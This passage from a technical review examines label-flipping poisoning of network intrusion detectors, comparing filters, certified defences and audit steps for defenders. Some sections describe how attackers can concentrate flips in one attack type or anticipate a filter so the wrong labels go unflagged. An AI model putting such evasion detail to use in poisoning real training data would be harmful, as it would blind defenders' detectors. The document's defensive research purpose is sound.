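That gives 5.45 for this version of CICIDS-2017, which has 32.5% benign traffic and nine classes, and 2.35 for MALTLS-22, which has 36.94% benign traffic and 23 classes. CLEID, the other unprotected detector in the comparison, scored exactly 2.35 on MALTLS-22 at 60% flips and was already close at 40%, with 4.93.

Flipped labels hurt CLEID more than ACID. With 20% of the labels in MALTLS-22 flipped, CLEID lost 31 points and ACID lost 13. CLEID blends pairs of flows into new artificial ones during training, and Yang and colleagues suspect that this spreads the wrong labels further. Detectors with almost equal scores on clean data can therefore need very different amounts of filtering.

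### Comparing whole systems

Yang and colleagues also compared CoLD with eight other methods. The table gives macro F1, averaged over three runs, with four different shares of the attack labels flipped to "benign". Each cell lists the MALTLS-22 score first, then the CICIDS-2017 score.

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACID (no filter) | 92.43; 99.27 | 80.01; 99.15 | 79.63; 98.05 | 69.48; 88.96 |
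| CLEID (no filter) | 91.42; 96.59 | 85.39; 93.83 | 60.71; 80.86 | 4.93; 34.66 |
| Decoupling | 91.30; 99.01 | 89.54; 98.99 | 90.00; 98.83 | 75.18; 94.88 |
| Co-teaching | 93.47; 99.74 | 92.57; 99.41 | 90.75; 98.34 | 73.25; 85.75 |
| Co-teaching+ | 91.12; 99.70 | 90.33; 99.58 | 89.23; 99.19 | 86.59; 97.10 |
| FINE | 75.76; 88.54 | 65.43; 85.15 | 64.96; 84.27 | 61.69; 74.25 |
| MORSE | 82.04; 98.48 | 79.36; 89.32 | 77.63; 85.55 | 74.13; 82.82 |
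| MCRe | 88.49; 98.86 | 85.66; 97.90 | 85.56; 97.06 | 85.49; 93.66 |
| CoLD | 92.97; 99.71 | 93.55; 99.55 | 91.91; 99.48 | 90.84; 98.32 |

Decoupling trains two networks and updates them only on flows they classify differently. FINE finds the main direction in which each class's learned features vary and removes flows that do not fit it.

On CICIDS-2017 with 20% flips, three of the methods that handle wrong labels scored below unfiltered ACID. ACID scored 98.05, MCRe 97.06, MORSE 85.55 and FINE 84.27. These systems use different networks, so the gaps don't directly measure the harm from filtering. Even with no flips, FINE scored 10.7 points below ACID, because it deletes correct labels, because its network is weaker, or both. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered its score by another 4.3 points.

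On clean CICIDS-2017 data, MORSE almost matched ACID. The flips lowered MORSE's score by 12.9 points and ACID's by only 1.2, so MORSE's way of handling wrong labels probably did harm. Yang and colleagues attribute this to MORSE's first network, which learns from the wrong labels and then chooses poorly which labels to drop. They had even given MORSE the true noise rate, which a defender would not know. On MALTLS-22, by contrast, 20% flips lowered MORSE's score by only 4.4 points and ACID's by 12.8. MORSE still scored lower there, but only because it had scored ten points lower on clean data.

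CoLD's lead is large on MALTLS-22 but negligible on CICIDS-2017 at low flip rates. With 10% flips on CICIDS-2017, Co-teaching+ scored 99.58 and CoLD 99.55, and both varied by more than 0.3 points between runs. Unfiltered ACID was 0.4 points behind CoLD. Yang and colleagues tested the statistical significance of CoLD's lead only against MCRe, not against Co-teaching+, its closest rival in several of these columns.

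The most surprising results are at 80% flips, where CoLD still scored 84.02 on MALTLS-22 and 93.54 on CICIDS-2017. In this test, four-fifths of every attack class was labeled "benign", so a method that learns from those labels ought to classify most attacks as benign. Yang and colleagues attribute CoLD's robustness at this rate to wrong labels being spread thinly over many classes. That is true of their symmetric noise but not of the asymmetric noise used here, where every flip goes to the same class. Another group should repeat the result before anyone relies on it.

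### One filter that helps on one dataset and hurts on another

Yao and colleagues gave every method in their comparison the same network structure, so differences between rows in the table depend less on the choice of model. They used two datasets, BoT-IoT and Malicious_TLS. Malicious_TLS has 22 kinds of encrypted malicious traffic and appears to come from the same recordings as MALTLS-22. The table gives accuracy with attack labels flipped to "benign" at random. Yao and colleagues do not state the number of runs.

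| Method | Malicious_TLS, 20% | Malicious_TLS, 40% | BoT-IoT, 20% | BoT-IoT, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 78.23 | 55.50 | 85.57 | 69.81 |
| DivideMix | 75.96 | 47.82 | 88.73 | 82.65 |
| Co-teaching | 83.01 | 65.54 | 97.56 | 82.38 |
| RAD | 87.35 | 53.88 | 91.16 | 85.05 |
| Deep k-NN (removes labels that differ from the neighbours') | 79.94 | 68.39 | 91.61 | 91.17 |
| Their two-stage method | 90.55 | 85.85 | 99.00 | 97.35 |

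With 40% of labels flipped, DivideMix lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on Malicious_TLS and raised it by 12.8 points on BoT-IoT. Yao and colleagues attribute the drop to the altered copies of each example that DivideMix trains on. There is no good way to alter a flow, so they improvised by perturbing some features at random or setting them to zero. But the same was true of BoT-IoT, where DivideMix helped. The number of classes may matter more, since Malicious_TLS has 23, including benign traffic, and BoT-IoT has five.

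RAD shows that a filter can stop helping as more labels are flipped. On Malicious_TLS, it gained nine points with 20% of labels flipped but lost nearly two with 40% flipped, even though it starts with a small set of correct labels that the other methods don't have.

Accuracy makes the failures look milder than they are. In the same experiment, a network trained with a loss function designed to resist wrong labels scored 36.25% on Malicious_TLS at both 20% and 40% flips. Co-teaching also scored 36.25% with 80% symmetric noise. Probably about 36% of the test flows are benign and these networks classified every flow as benign. If so, a detector that misses every attack scores 36.25%, and the unfiltered network's 55.50% is only about 19 points higher.

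The two-stage method scored highest in every column, and Yao and colleagues tested which stage was responsible by skipping each in turn. Accuracy fell most when they skipped the second stage, which assigns labels from neighbouring flows, and trained only on the low-loss half of the data. It also fell substantially when they skipped the first stage, which discards high-loss labels. Discarding those labels therefore helped when relabelling followed but worked poorly on its own. They give no score for clean labels, so it is impossible to tell how much of the lost accuracy either stage recovered.

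### Fewer wrong labels, but not always better detection

Some studies measure recovery by counting the wrong labels that remain. *Low-Quality Training Data Only?* does this for RAPIER, which relabels flows by how densely they cluster. A security company supplied 2.9 million benign and 790,000 malicious encrypted flows, with labels checked by its experts. RAPIER trained on small samples from 2017 with 20% to 45% of the labels flipped at random. After correction, fewer than 4.3% of the labels were wrong.

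On public data, RAPIER left more errors, 8.54% on the DNS traffic and 15.81% on the 2018 data. These figures barely changed with the original noise rate. If RAPIER leaves about 16% of labels wrong whatever it starts with, it would fix most of the errors in a dataset with 45% wrong labels, fix few in one with 20%, and add errors to one with 5%. Nobody reports a test with noise below 20%. In the worked example, where the attacker has flipped 2% of all labels, even the company's 4.3% would mean more wrong labels after correction than before.

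The retrained detector had an F1 of 77.3 on the company's data from later years, far better than any of the alternatives. Label correction alone does not explain most of this, because RAPIER also creates artificial training examples to imitate malware that does not exist yet. In a separate test, apparently with correct labels throughout, the detector scored 26 without the artificial examples and 77 with them. Even with a perfect label filter, the detector would therefore have missed most attacks without these examples, because malware from 2017 differed too much from malware from later years.

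On the public datasets, RAPIER recovered fully from flipped labels on the 2018 data but not on the DNS traffic. The whole system scored 77 on the 2018 data with correct labels and 79 with 30% of labels flipped. On the DNS traffic, its score fell 15 points, from 93 to 78. When the researchers trained it on the 2018 data and added the DNS attacks to the test, it scored 70 with correct labels and 86 with flipped ones. Wrong labels should not improve a detector, so the correct-label and flipped-label experiments probably differed in something besides the labels.

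### How the test conditions differ from an attack

Nearly all of these experiments flipped labels at random, so every attack class kept some correct labels for the filters to compare with the flipped ones. The main exception is the missing-threat-intelligence test in *Low-Quality Training Data Only?*, which labeled one whole type of malware as normal. RAPIER's average F1 hardly changed, at 80 on both the DNS traffic and the 2018 data. But that average covers all malware in the test, and *Low-Quality Training Data Only?* doesn't report separate recall for the mislabeled type, the only type that matters to an attacker who has hidden it. A detector that missed one of six equally common types completely would still have a recall of 83% if it caught everything else.

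The mix of traffic also makes flipped labels easier to filter out. In Yang and colleagues' rebalanced CICIDS-2017, where only 32.5% of the flows are benign, flipping 20% of the attack labels makes 29% of the benign-labelled flows wrong, compared with 2.2% in the worked example. The table shows how this affects a filter that catches 90% of flips and wrongly flags 2% of correct labels.

| Data, with 20% of attack labels flipped | Benign-labelled flows that are flips | Filter precision |
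|---|---|---|
| Rebalanced CICIDS-2017 | 29% | 95% |
| Worked example | 2.2% | 50% |

A filter could therefore perform very well on the rebalanced data and still discard as many good labels as bad ones on ordinary traffic. MALTLS-22 kept its original mix of malicious and benign flows, but 63% of them are malicious, a higher share than any ordinary network would have.

The final score also falls when attacks are rarer in the test data, because the same detector has more benign flows on which to raise false alarms. RAPIER's F1 on the DNS traffic was 78 with ten benign flows for each malicious one and 52 with fifty. On the 2018 data, the same change lowered F1 from 79 to 68.

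The researchers who built each method also ran its rivals, and the rivals' scores vary between papers. With 20% of attack labels flipped, Yao and colleagues report an accuracy of 83.01 for Co-teaching on Malicious_TLS, while Yang and colleagues report a macro F1 of 90.75 for it on MALTLS-22. The second figure is higher even though macro F1 is usually lower than accuracy when some classes are rare. The two groups prepared the data differently and used different networks, and these choices evidently changed Co-teaching's score by about as much as many of the gains the papers report. A defender choosing between filters should test them on local data with known flips planted in it.

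### Flipped labels in a replay buffer

All the results so far are for detectors trained once on a complete dataset. Some operators update a detector whenever a new attack appears. A network trained only on new data quickly forgets the old classes, so the system stores a sample of old flows, called a replay buffer, and mixes it into each update. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens if an attacker can edit the labels in that buffer.

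The detector learned eight classes of CICIDS-2017 in four stages, two classes per stage. The buffer held 1% of the training flows from each earlier class, or about 6,800 flows by the last stage. After each stage, the simulated attacker changed every label in the buffer to another class at random. Each result comes from a single run.

| Training | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer with correct labels | 99.95 | 99.57 |
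| Buffer with every label flipped | 0.53 | 20.74 |
| No buffer | 0.52 | 0.14 |

The 1% is the size of the buffer, and every label in the buffer was flipped, so this result does not show the effect of a 1% flip rate. Accuracy was almost the same, at 0.52, when the buffer held 10% of the flows and all their labels were flipped.

Ariffin and colleagues say that the poisoned detector puts almost everything into one class. That description better fits the detector trained without a buffer. The two attacks learned in the last stage make up 0.52% of the test flows, and a detector that labelled every flow as the more common of the two would have an accuracy of 0.52% and a macro F1 of 0.13%. The poisoned detector's macro F1 of 20.74% is far too high for that. It probably still recognised the latest attacks and mislabelled nearly everything else, as it had learned to do from the flipped buffer.

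The paper did not test a filter, but its figures show that recovery depends on whether flagged flows are deleted or relabeled. Suppose a filter found every flipped label in the buffer. Deleting those flows would empty the buffer and leave the detector's accuracy at about 0.52, no better than without the filter. Restoring the correct labels would recover almost all of the lost performance.

The collapse is partly due to the setup, in which benign traffic appeared only in the first stage. In a second setup, benign traffic appeared at every stage, as it would on a real network, and the detector without a buffer had an accuracy of 77.07. Its macro F1 was only 35.38 because it had forgotten most of the older attacks. Ariffin and colleagues flipped labels only in the first setup, so how much damage flipped labels would do in the more realistic one is unknown.

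An operator who keeps the original training data could find every flipped label by comparing each stored label with the original, which is simpler than any statistical filter. This works because the attacker changes the labels after the system has copied the flows into the buffer.

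## Which flipped labels the filters miss

A defender who has neither an untouched copy of the labels nor an independent labeller has to infer a flow's correct label from similar flows. Loss filters, votes among models and nearest-neighbour filters all do this in different ways. The inference fails when most of the similar flows are mislabelled.

### When most of an attack type is flipped

Suppose a dataset of 100,000 flows includes 300 from one attack type, and an attacker flips the labels on 240 of them to "benign". Only 0.24% of all labels are wrong, but 80% of the labels on this attack type are wrong, and the filters use those labels for comparison.

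| Check | One of the 240 flipped labels | One of the 60 correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss, if the network cannot tell the 300 flows apart | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| Labels of the 20 nearest neighbours | About 16 benign, 4 attack: accepted | About 16 benign, 4 attack: flagged |
| Out-of-fold prediction, four folds | About 180 benign and 45 attack labels in training: accepted | About 180 benign and 45 attack labels in training: flagged |

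All three filters flag the 60 correct labels and accept the 240 wrong ones. Deleting or relabeling the 60 flagged flows makes the detector worse. Before this change, the detector gives flows of this type a probability of about 0.2 of being an attack, so an operator with a sensitive alarm threshold might still see them. Afterward, that probability falls to almost zero.

Missing the whole attack type lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points on test data with the same mix of traffic. The number of flips is also a poor measure of the danger. If the attacker had flipped 240 of the 10,000 attack labels at random, only about seven would have belonged to this type, and the type's other 293 labels would have made those flips detectable.

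One countermeasure is to look for suspicious groups of flows instead of suspicious labels. The defender clusters the flows by their features alone and lists every cluster that contains both "benign" and "attack" labels, whichever is more common. An analyst then checks ten flows from each listed cluster against the recorded packets. In the example, all ten turn out to be attacks, although the dataset labels about eight of them benign. This method requires stored packets and features that put the 300 flows in the same cluster. Checking benign-labelled flows at random would take far longer, because only one in 376 has a flipped label. For a 95% chance of finding even one, the analyst would need to check about 1,125 flows, which would take 56 hours at three minutes each.

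If the attacker flips all 300 labels, the whole cluster is labeled "benign" and nothing in the dataset looks wrong. The defender then needs outside evidence, such as a trusted set that contains this attack type or the results of rerunning a rule engine on the recorded packets.

### Flips that leave no disagreement

Filters can miss a flipped label even when every other label is correct, because some attack flows look like benign traffic. A slow password-guessing attempt may have the same duration and byte counts as an employee's failed login. Its nearest neighbours are then employees' logins, correctly labelled "benign", so a label flipped to "benign" matches theirs. A stricter threshold would flag the employees' logins as well.

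Better features can separate password guessing from normal use. The number of failed logins from one address in an hour would expose the guessing, but computing it requires records that still contain addresses and times. If no available feature separates the attack from normal use, the defender needs other evidence for the label, such as the server's login records. The flip also does less damage in that case, because a detector with the same features would struggle to recognise the attack even with correct labels.

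A flip in a source that several labellers copy leaves no disagreement either, so finding it takes a labeller with separate evidence.

### Features that never saw the labels

Many neighbour-based filters measure similarity with features from a network trained on the suspect labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested how much this weakens the filters. They used the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 and an attack called FLIP, which changes 3% of the labels and none of the images. FLIP creates a backdoor, which makes the trained network misclassify one class only when an image contains a certain pattern. Unlike the backdoors set aside at the start, FLIP doesn't add the pattern to the training data.

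The filter's suspicion score for each image was the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that had a different label. Dey and Islam kept the images, labels and scoring rule fixed and changed only the features used to find neighbours. They measured the filter's performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every wrong label scores above every correct one.

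| Features, in an attack that makes the network mistake dogs for cats | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the flipped labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels | 0.967 |
| Same network as in the first row, trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

The last row is a control, since a defender with correct labels would not need a filter. It shows that training on labels does not alone produce poor features. The features fail because the network fitted the flipped labels. It learned to place a dog labelled as a cat among the cats, where the dog's neighbours support the wrong label.

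This result is relevant to several of the traffic filters. The relabelling stage of Yao and colleagues, for example, compares flows by the features a network learns from the suspect labels. That network trains for only ten epochs, compared with 200 here, so its features may be less distorted. Dey and Islam also tried flagging images by the trained network's loss, which gave an AUROC of 0.757 on the same attack. To catch 90% of the flips, that filter would have deleted 29,393 correctly labelled images. This is not a fair test of loss filters in general, because Dey and Islam measured the losses after training, and a loss filter should use losses measured before the network memorises the labels.

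A filter with a high AUROC can still be of little use when flips are rare, because even if it wrongly flags only a small share of the clean examples, those can outnumber the flips. It can also leave the detector unsafe. Dey and Islam deleted the 2,728 dog images that scored highest on the neighbour test with DINOv2 features, but the backdoor in the retrained network still worked 54% of the time.

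Dey and Islam also estimated how many flips the neighbour test would miss. For each pair of classes, they counted the images of one class that would pass the test with the other class's label because at least half their neighbours already had it. Of 5,000 dogs, 265 would pass as cats, but no truck would pass as a deer. A related filter, which compares each image with the average of each class, cut the success of the truck attack from 99.7% to 0.2%, though this was the only pair tested with a count of zero. On the three pairs with a count above zero, the attack still succeeded about a quarter of the time. A defender with a trusted set could make the same count for each attack class against benign traffic to learn which classes need another source of labels. The count is a minimum, because several flipped examples that are similar can help one another pass the test.

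### Whether traffic has an equivalent

Features that don't depend on the labels are easy to get for network traffic. They include the recorded durations and byte counts, and the representations that CoLD learns without labels before it fits a layer to the suspect labels. A defender who compares neighbours using either kind of feature avoids the distortion in the first row of the table.

Features that also group flows by their true class are harder to get. DINOv2's features group CIFAR-10 images by class because it trained on web images of similar objects, and a nearest-neighbour classifier using them labels 96.3% of CIFAR-10 correctly. Dey and Islam warn that examples of the same class may not group together in kinds of data the model has never seen. Flow features have a similar weakness, because an encoder trained without labels isn't specifically trained to separate an attack from benign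 traffic of similar size and timing.

The closer equivalent of DINOv2 would be an encoder trained without labels on traffic from many networks. That traffic would need to include the defender's protocols and the attack types in question, and be recorded in the same format as the defender's. Even then, the encoder might separate flows by application or by network more clearly than by whether they are malicious. The defender can test this by planting known flips in local data, running the same neighbour test on two or more sets of features, and comparing the results. The extra computing time is modest if an encoder already exists. On CIFAR-10, running the images through DINOv2 took 8% as long as training the network once.

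### Attackers who anticipate the filter

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) found that attackers who anticipate data sanitisation can get past some outlier-detection filters, according to the survey by Goldblum and colleagues.

Dey and Islam simulated an attacker who knew the filter's features and scoring rule. The filter based on class averages had produced the best retrained networks against the ordinary attack, but it found 1.4% of the flips in the dog images when the attacker planned for it. The simpler neighbour test found 58.5% of the same flips. Switching to the neighbour test would not be enough to protect the defender, because the networks retrained after either filter were about equally vulnerable.

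Staying hidden weakened the attack. Dey and Islam's figures imply that the hidden flips would have made the backdoor work less than 30% of the time even without a filter, compared with 95% for an attacker who ignored the filter. A filter can therefore limit the damage from flips it never flags. However, the simulated attacker did not redesign the attack around the filter, and a more capable one might do better.

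Keeping the learning algorithm secret is a weak countermeasure. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) assume that the attacker knows the algorithm perfectly. They build a classifier with a robustness guarantee instead of trying to recognise the flips.

### Guarantees from random label noise

The guarantee, called a certificate, is a number r attached to each prediction. Changing r or fewer training labels cannot alter the prediction, even if an attacker chooses which ones. So if the training data already contains at most r flipped labels, the prediction is the same as it would have been with the original labels.

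For two classes, Rosenfeld and colleagues get the certificate by adding noise of their own. Imagine flipping every training label with probability q, training a classifier, and repeating this many times. The final prediction is the majority vote of these classifiers. An attacker's few flips make little difference to a set of labels that is already full of random ones, so a clear majority should survive them. If p is the share of the vote for the winning class, the prediction cannot change as long as

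- r ≤ −ln(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) × ln((1 − q)/q)]

With q = 0.4, r is 19 when the majority is 99% of the vote and 6 when it is 90%. Each of the attacker's flips counts for more when there is less noise. At q = 0.1, even 99% of the vote doesn't guarantee protection against a single flip. But adding noise leaves the classifiers less to learn from, which tends to shrink the majority. An exact calculation takes longer than this formula but certifies about twice as many flips.

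Rosenfeld and colleagues can calculate a lower bound on p without training all these classifiers, because they use a linear classifier whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. Their method requires features that were not learned from the suspect labels, for example features from a network trained on a similar task.

In a test with 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, an attacker who could flip at most 23 labels, chosen separately for each test image, could change an ordinary model's answer on more than 99% of the test images. The certified classifier labeled 81.3% of them correctly with a guarantee that up to 23 flips would not change its answer. On CIFAR-10, it was correct and certified against 175 flips on half the test images.

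A certificate guarantees only that the detector's answer stays the same, so a detector that calls every flow benign would have a perfect certificate even though it misses every attack. For intrusion detection, the useful figure is the share of each attack type that the detector both recognises and certifies.

### Guarantees from voting on separate partitions

In the time-sliced models of Cretu and colleagues, corrupting one slice could change only one vote. Levine and Feizi (2020) turn this property into a certificate in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. They divide the training data into k non-overlapping partitions using a rule that ignores the labels, train one model on each, and predict the class with the most votes.

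Suppose the leading class has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂. Each flipped label is in exactly one partition, so it can change at most one model's vote. In the worst case, every flip moves one vote from the leader to the runner-up. After r flips,

- votes for the leader ≥ n₁ − r
- votes for the runner-up ≤ n₂ + r

If the leader has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the leader is certain to win after r flips when n₁ − r > n₂ + r, which means r < (n₁ − n₂)/2. If 100 models vote 70 to 30, the prediction is safe against 19 flips. Twenty flips could produce a 50–50 tie, so the prediction is safe against 20 only if the tie-breaking rule favours the leader.

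More partitions allow larger certificates but leave each model with fewer labels. Levine and Feizi reduce this trade-off by letting all the models share features learned from the whole dataset without labels. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the number of flips at which half the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Partitions | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified flips |
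|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 |
| 250 | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 |

According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), this kind of guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger needs poisoned training data to work. But FLIP changed 1,500 labels, almost four times the best figure in the table.

For rare attacks, the defence again needs a majority of correct labels. If a model recognises the attack only when its partition contains a correctly labelled example, the 300 flows from the earlier example can produce at most 300 votes for the attack. With 300 partitions and one example in each, a unanimous vote would certify the prediction against 149 flips, or 150 if the tie-breaking rule favours the attack. Fewer partitions mean fewer votes, and with more than 300, some models would have no example and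 vote "benign". No number of partitions can therefore protect detection of this attack type against 240 flips.

Repeated flows violate the proof's assumption that no example appears twice. The defender can merge exact duplicates and give each merged flow the most common label among its copies. One flip then still changes at most one label, so the proof holds.

The proof depends only on each corruption staying inside one partition, so a defender could put all the labels from one analyst account in the same partition. The certificate would then apply to the number of compromised accounts rather than the number of flipped labels. The result of a 70–30 vote would stay the same with up to 19 compromised accounts, however many labels each had changed. The defender would need at least 100 accounts that do not share a source, and most of them must have labelled the attack in question.

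Levine and Feizi's calculation also assumes that a single flip can change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the number of flips each model can withstand. If every model in the 70–30 vote needed three flips to change its vote, an attacker would need 60 flips to force a tie, and the certificate would rise from 19 to 59.

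On CIFAR-10, the median certificate with ten partitions was up to 26.5% larger than the older method's with 1,000 partitions. That could help with rare attacks, since each of the ten partitions would hold about 30 of the 300 flows. However, the exact calculation for neural networks applies to infinitely wide ones, which behave like a simpler kind of model. A defender would have to use such a model or accept a looser bound.

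### Training that resists flips without removing them

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) presents FLORAL, which is built around a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier whose boundary between two classes depends on a subset of the training examples. In each round, a simulated attacker flips a few labels among the examples that currently influence the boundary most, and the SVM takes one training step on the altered labels. The next round uses a new selection. Over many rounds, the boundary depends less on any single label. FLORAL does not remove labels or provide a certificate.

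Some simulated flips restore labels that a real attacker has already changed. Bal and colleagues report that FLORAL corrected 25% to 35% of the poisoned labels this way.

FLORAL's gains were largest on 2,000 artificial two-dimensional points. With 25% of the labels flipped, it finished training with an accuracy of 76.8%, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary SVM. On film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, FLORAL reached 86.4%. RoBERTa, a language model trained on the same flipped labels, scored 77.2%, but an ordinary SVM using features from RoBERTa scored 85.8%, so FLORAL itself added only 0.6 points. Relabelling by nearest neighbours, the method of Paudice and colleagues, scored 70.6% on the same reviews, well below the SVM with no filter.

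FLORAL needs no trusted set, but the defender has to choose how many labels the simulated attacker may flip. Bal and colleagues did not test it on network traffic. FLORAL is unlikely to help with the attack type that has 240 of its 300 labels flipped. The 60 correct labels differ from the labels of the flows around them, so those 60 flows would probably be among the most influential examples, and the simulated attacker would often flip their labels too.

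## Testing the cleaned data and the retrained detector

A filter can flag thousands of labels and still miss the ones that hide an attack. Before deployment, the defender therefore has to test both the cleaned data and the detector trained on it. The steps below come from separate studies and guidance, and nobody has tested them as one procedure:

1. Freeze the labelled data and record its hash, a short code computed from the data that changes if any label changes.
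2. Secure a trusted set that contains every attack type the detector must report. Nobody who can edit the training labels should be able to edit this set.
3. Run the filter on a copy of the data, and measure what it misses with planted flips and a random audit.
4. Retrain the detector on the cleaned copy. Train two more detectors for comparison, one on the frozen data and one on a randomly thinned copy.
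5. Compare the three detectors on the trusted set, on later traffic and on a second network.
6. Release, review further or reject, using limits written down before step 3.
7. Keep the frozen data, the list of changed labels and the previous detector, so that the operator can restore them.

### Freezing the data

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and its partner agencies, gives rules for the first step. The data owner cryptographically signs the original version, and whoever makes a later change signs the revision. Changes go into an append-only record. The operator checks the signature before every training run and, if the check fails, aborts the training and audits the whole database. The agencies also recommend cleaning the data before each training run, so the seven steps apply to the first training run and every retraining.

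A Merkle tree lets the defender check single labels. The defender hashes each flow together with its label, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one code, the root, remains. Changing any label changes the root. Verifying one of 100,000 flows against the root takes at most 17 further hashes. The defender can also compare the cleaned copy with the frozen one flow by flow, and the two should differ only where the filter flagged a label.

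A hash detects only changes made after someone records the hash. If an attacker edits the attack schedule before the script assigns labels, the wrong labels receive a valid signature. Each label source should therefore sign its output when producing it. The defender still needs the tests below.

### Planting known flips

As Pickler and colleagues point out, the defender usually has no list of wrong labels to tune a filter on. The defender can create one by copying the data, changing 200 attack labels to "benign", and recording which ones were changed. The defender then runs the complete filter on the copy with its usual settings. If the filter flags 170 of the 200, its recall is 85%, with a 95% interval of about 79% to 89%.

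*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) plots the share of planted flips found at each score threshold, for handwritten digits and chest X-rays. The same plot helps a defender choose the threshold for a traffic filter. The defender should then plant a new batch of flips for the final measurement, because recall on the batch used to choose the threshold will be too high.

The result holds only for flips like those planted. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) plants three kinds of error in image data, and its error detector's recall was 8% higher for changed labels than for deleted ones. Traffic data has a similar problem. In the earlier example, an attacker flipped the labels of 240 of the 300 flows in one attack type. If the defender plants 200 flips at random among all the remaining attack labels, only about one will belong to this type.

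The defender should therefore also plant flipped labels in one attack type at a time, at several rates. The table shows the expected results for a filter that flags an example's label when more than half of the example's 20 nearest neighbours have a different label, assuming that all 20 belong to the same attack type.

| Share of the type's labels flipped | Flipped labels flagged | Correct labels flagged |
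|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.7% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 76% | 13% |
| 60% | 13% | 76% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

This test can also expose flips that were already there. Suppose 240 of the 300 labels for an attack type were already flipped. The defender sees only the 60 remaining attack labels and plants 12 flips, intending a rate of 20%. The true rate is then 84%, and the filter finds almost none of the 12. When recall is this low at a planted rate of 20%, either most of the type's labels were already wrong or its flows look like benign traffic. An analyst should inspect the type in both cases.

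Planted flips have a bias that the defender cannot remove, because they come from attack flows whose labels the attacker left alone. If the attacker flipped the attacks that most resemble benign traffic, flips planted among the remaining attacks are easier to find, and the measured recall is too high.

### Auditing the labels that the filter left alone

An analyst can also check a random sample of the benign labels that the filter did not flag, using the recorded packets or other evidence the attacker could not reach. If a share p of these labels is wrong, the chance that n checks find no error is

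- (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If the error rate is p, the chance that n checks find no error falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if n checks find no error, the error rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence.

| Error rate to rule out | Checks needed, all without an error | Time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% (the worked example before filtering) | 137 | 7 hours |
| 0.24% (240 flips in one attack type) | 1,250 | 63 hours |

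The 0.24% is a share of all 100,000 labels. The share among benign-labelled flows alone is 0.27%, so the earlier estimate for this case was slightly lower, at 1,125 checks.

Finding no errors in the shorter audit is weak evidence against a concentrated attack. With 240 flips in the data, 137 checks would miss all of them 69% of the time. The longer audit can be too strict if the defender insists on finding no errors. A filter that catches 1,800 of 2,000 flips leaves 0.23% of the unflagged labels wrong, and 1,250 checks would find at least one of these errors about 94% of the time. The defender should decide beforehand what error rate is acceptable. Finding one error in n checks raises the upper limit on the error rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the analyst recognises only 80% of attacks, the limit is 3.75/n even when the checks find no errors.

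Checking some of the flagged labels gives the filter's precision, which planted flips cannot measure. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, connect the two measurements:

- share of labels flagged = share of labels wrong × recall / precision

Suppose the filter flags 3,600 flows, an analyst finds that half the labels in a random sample of them are wrong, and the filter catches 85% of deliberately planted flips. The data then contains about 3,600 × 0.5 / 0.85 = 2,100 wrong labels. This method works better for rare flips than counting flags does. If the data had only 200 flips, checking 100 flagged labels would find about nine of them. That would prove that some labels are wrong, but not that an attacker changed them.

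### Why overall accuracy hides a lost attack type

The final judgement should be based on the retrained detector, because a filter that scores better at finding flipped labels can still leave a more dangerous model. In one of the attacks that Dey and Islam studied, confident learning ranked the flipped labels better than a rival filter did, but the backdoor worked 2.6 times as often after confident learning was used.

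Overall accuracy is the wrong measure for this judgement. If an attack type makes up a share β of the test data, missing all of it costs at most β:

- loss of accuracy = β × (old recall − new recall) ≤ β

If a traffic type makes up 3% of the data, errors on it can lower accuracy by at most three points, though accuracy can fall further if the flipped labels also cause errors on other traffic. Macro F1 is more sensitive but can still obscure a failure on one type. With 15 classes, macro F1 drops by at most 6.7 points when only one class's F1 score falls to zero.

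*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) shows that flipped labels can leave overall accuracy unchanged, though it uses sound recordings of vehicles at Melbourne intersections, not network data. Of about 9,600 clips, 84.4% are cars and 2.7% are trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 trucks as cars, 0.5% of the dataset, and trained a neural network on the result. Over three runs, the network classified an average of 95.7% of the test trucks as cars. Its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as with correct labels.

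The bound is simple arithmetic and does not depend on this experiment, which has some weaknesses. Losing nearly all the trucks could have lowered accuracy by up to 2.6 points, yet accuracy did not fall. Either the original network already misclassified many trucks as something other than cars, or it did worse than the attacked network on other vehicles. Dahme gives no truck recall for the original network, so we can't tell which. The strongest attack also supposedly flipped 192 truck labels, although the training data held only about 182 trucks.

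A falling false-alarm rate can also be misleading. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports tests of a small quantum classifier trained on network data with 1,134 attack labels. The classifier missed no attacks when 113 of those labels were flipped, but it missed 38.7% when 170 were flipped. False alarms fell as more labels were flipped, because the classifier marked more traffic as benign.

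### Recall per attack type at a fixed alert budget

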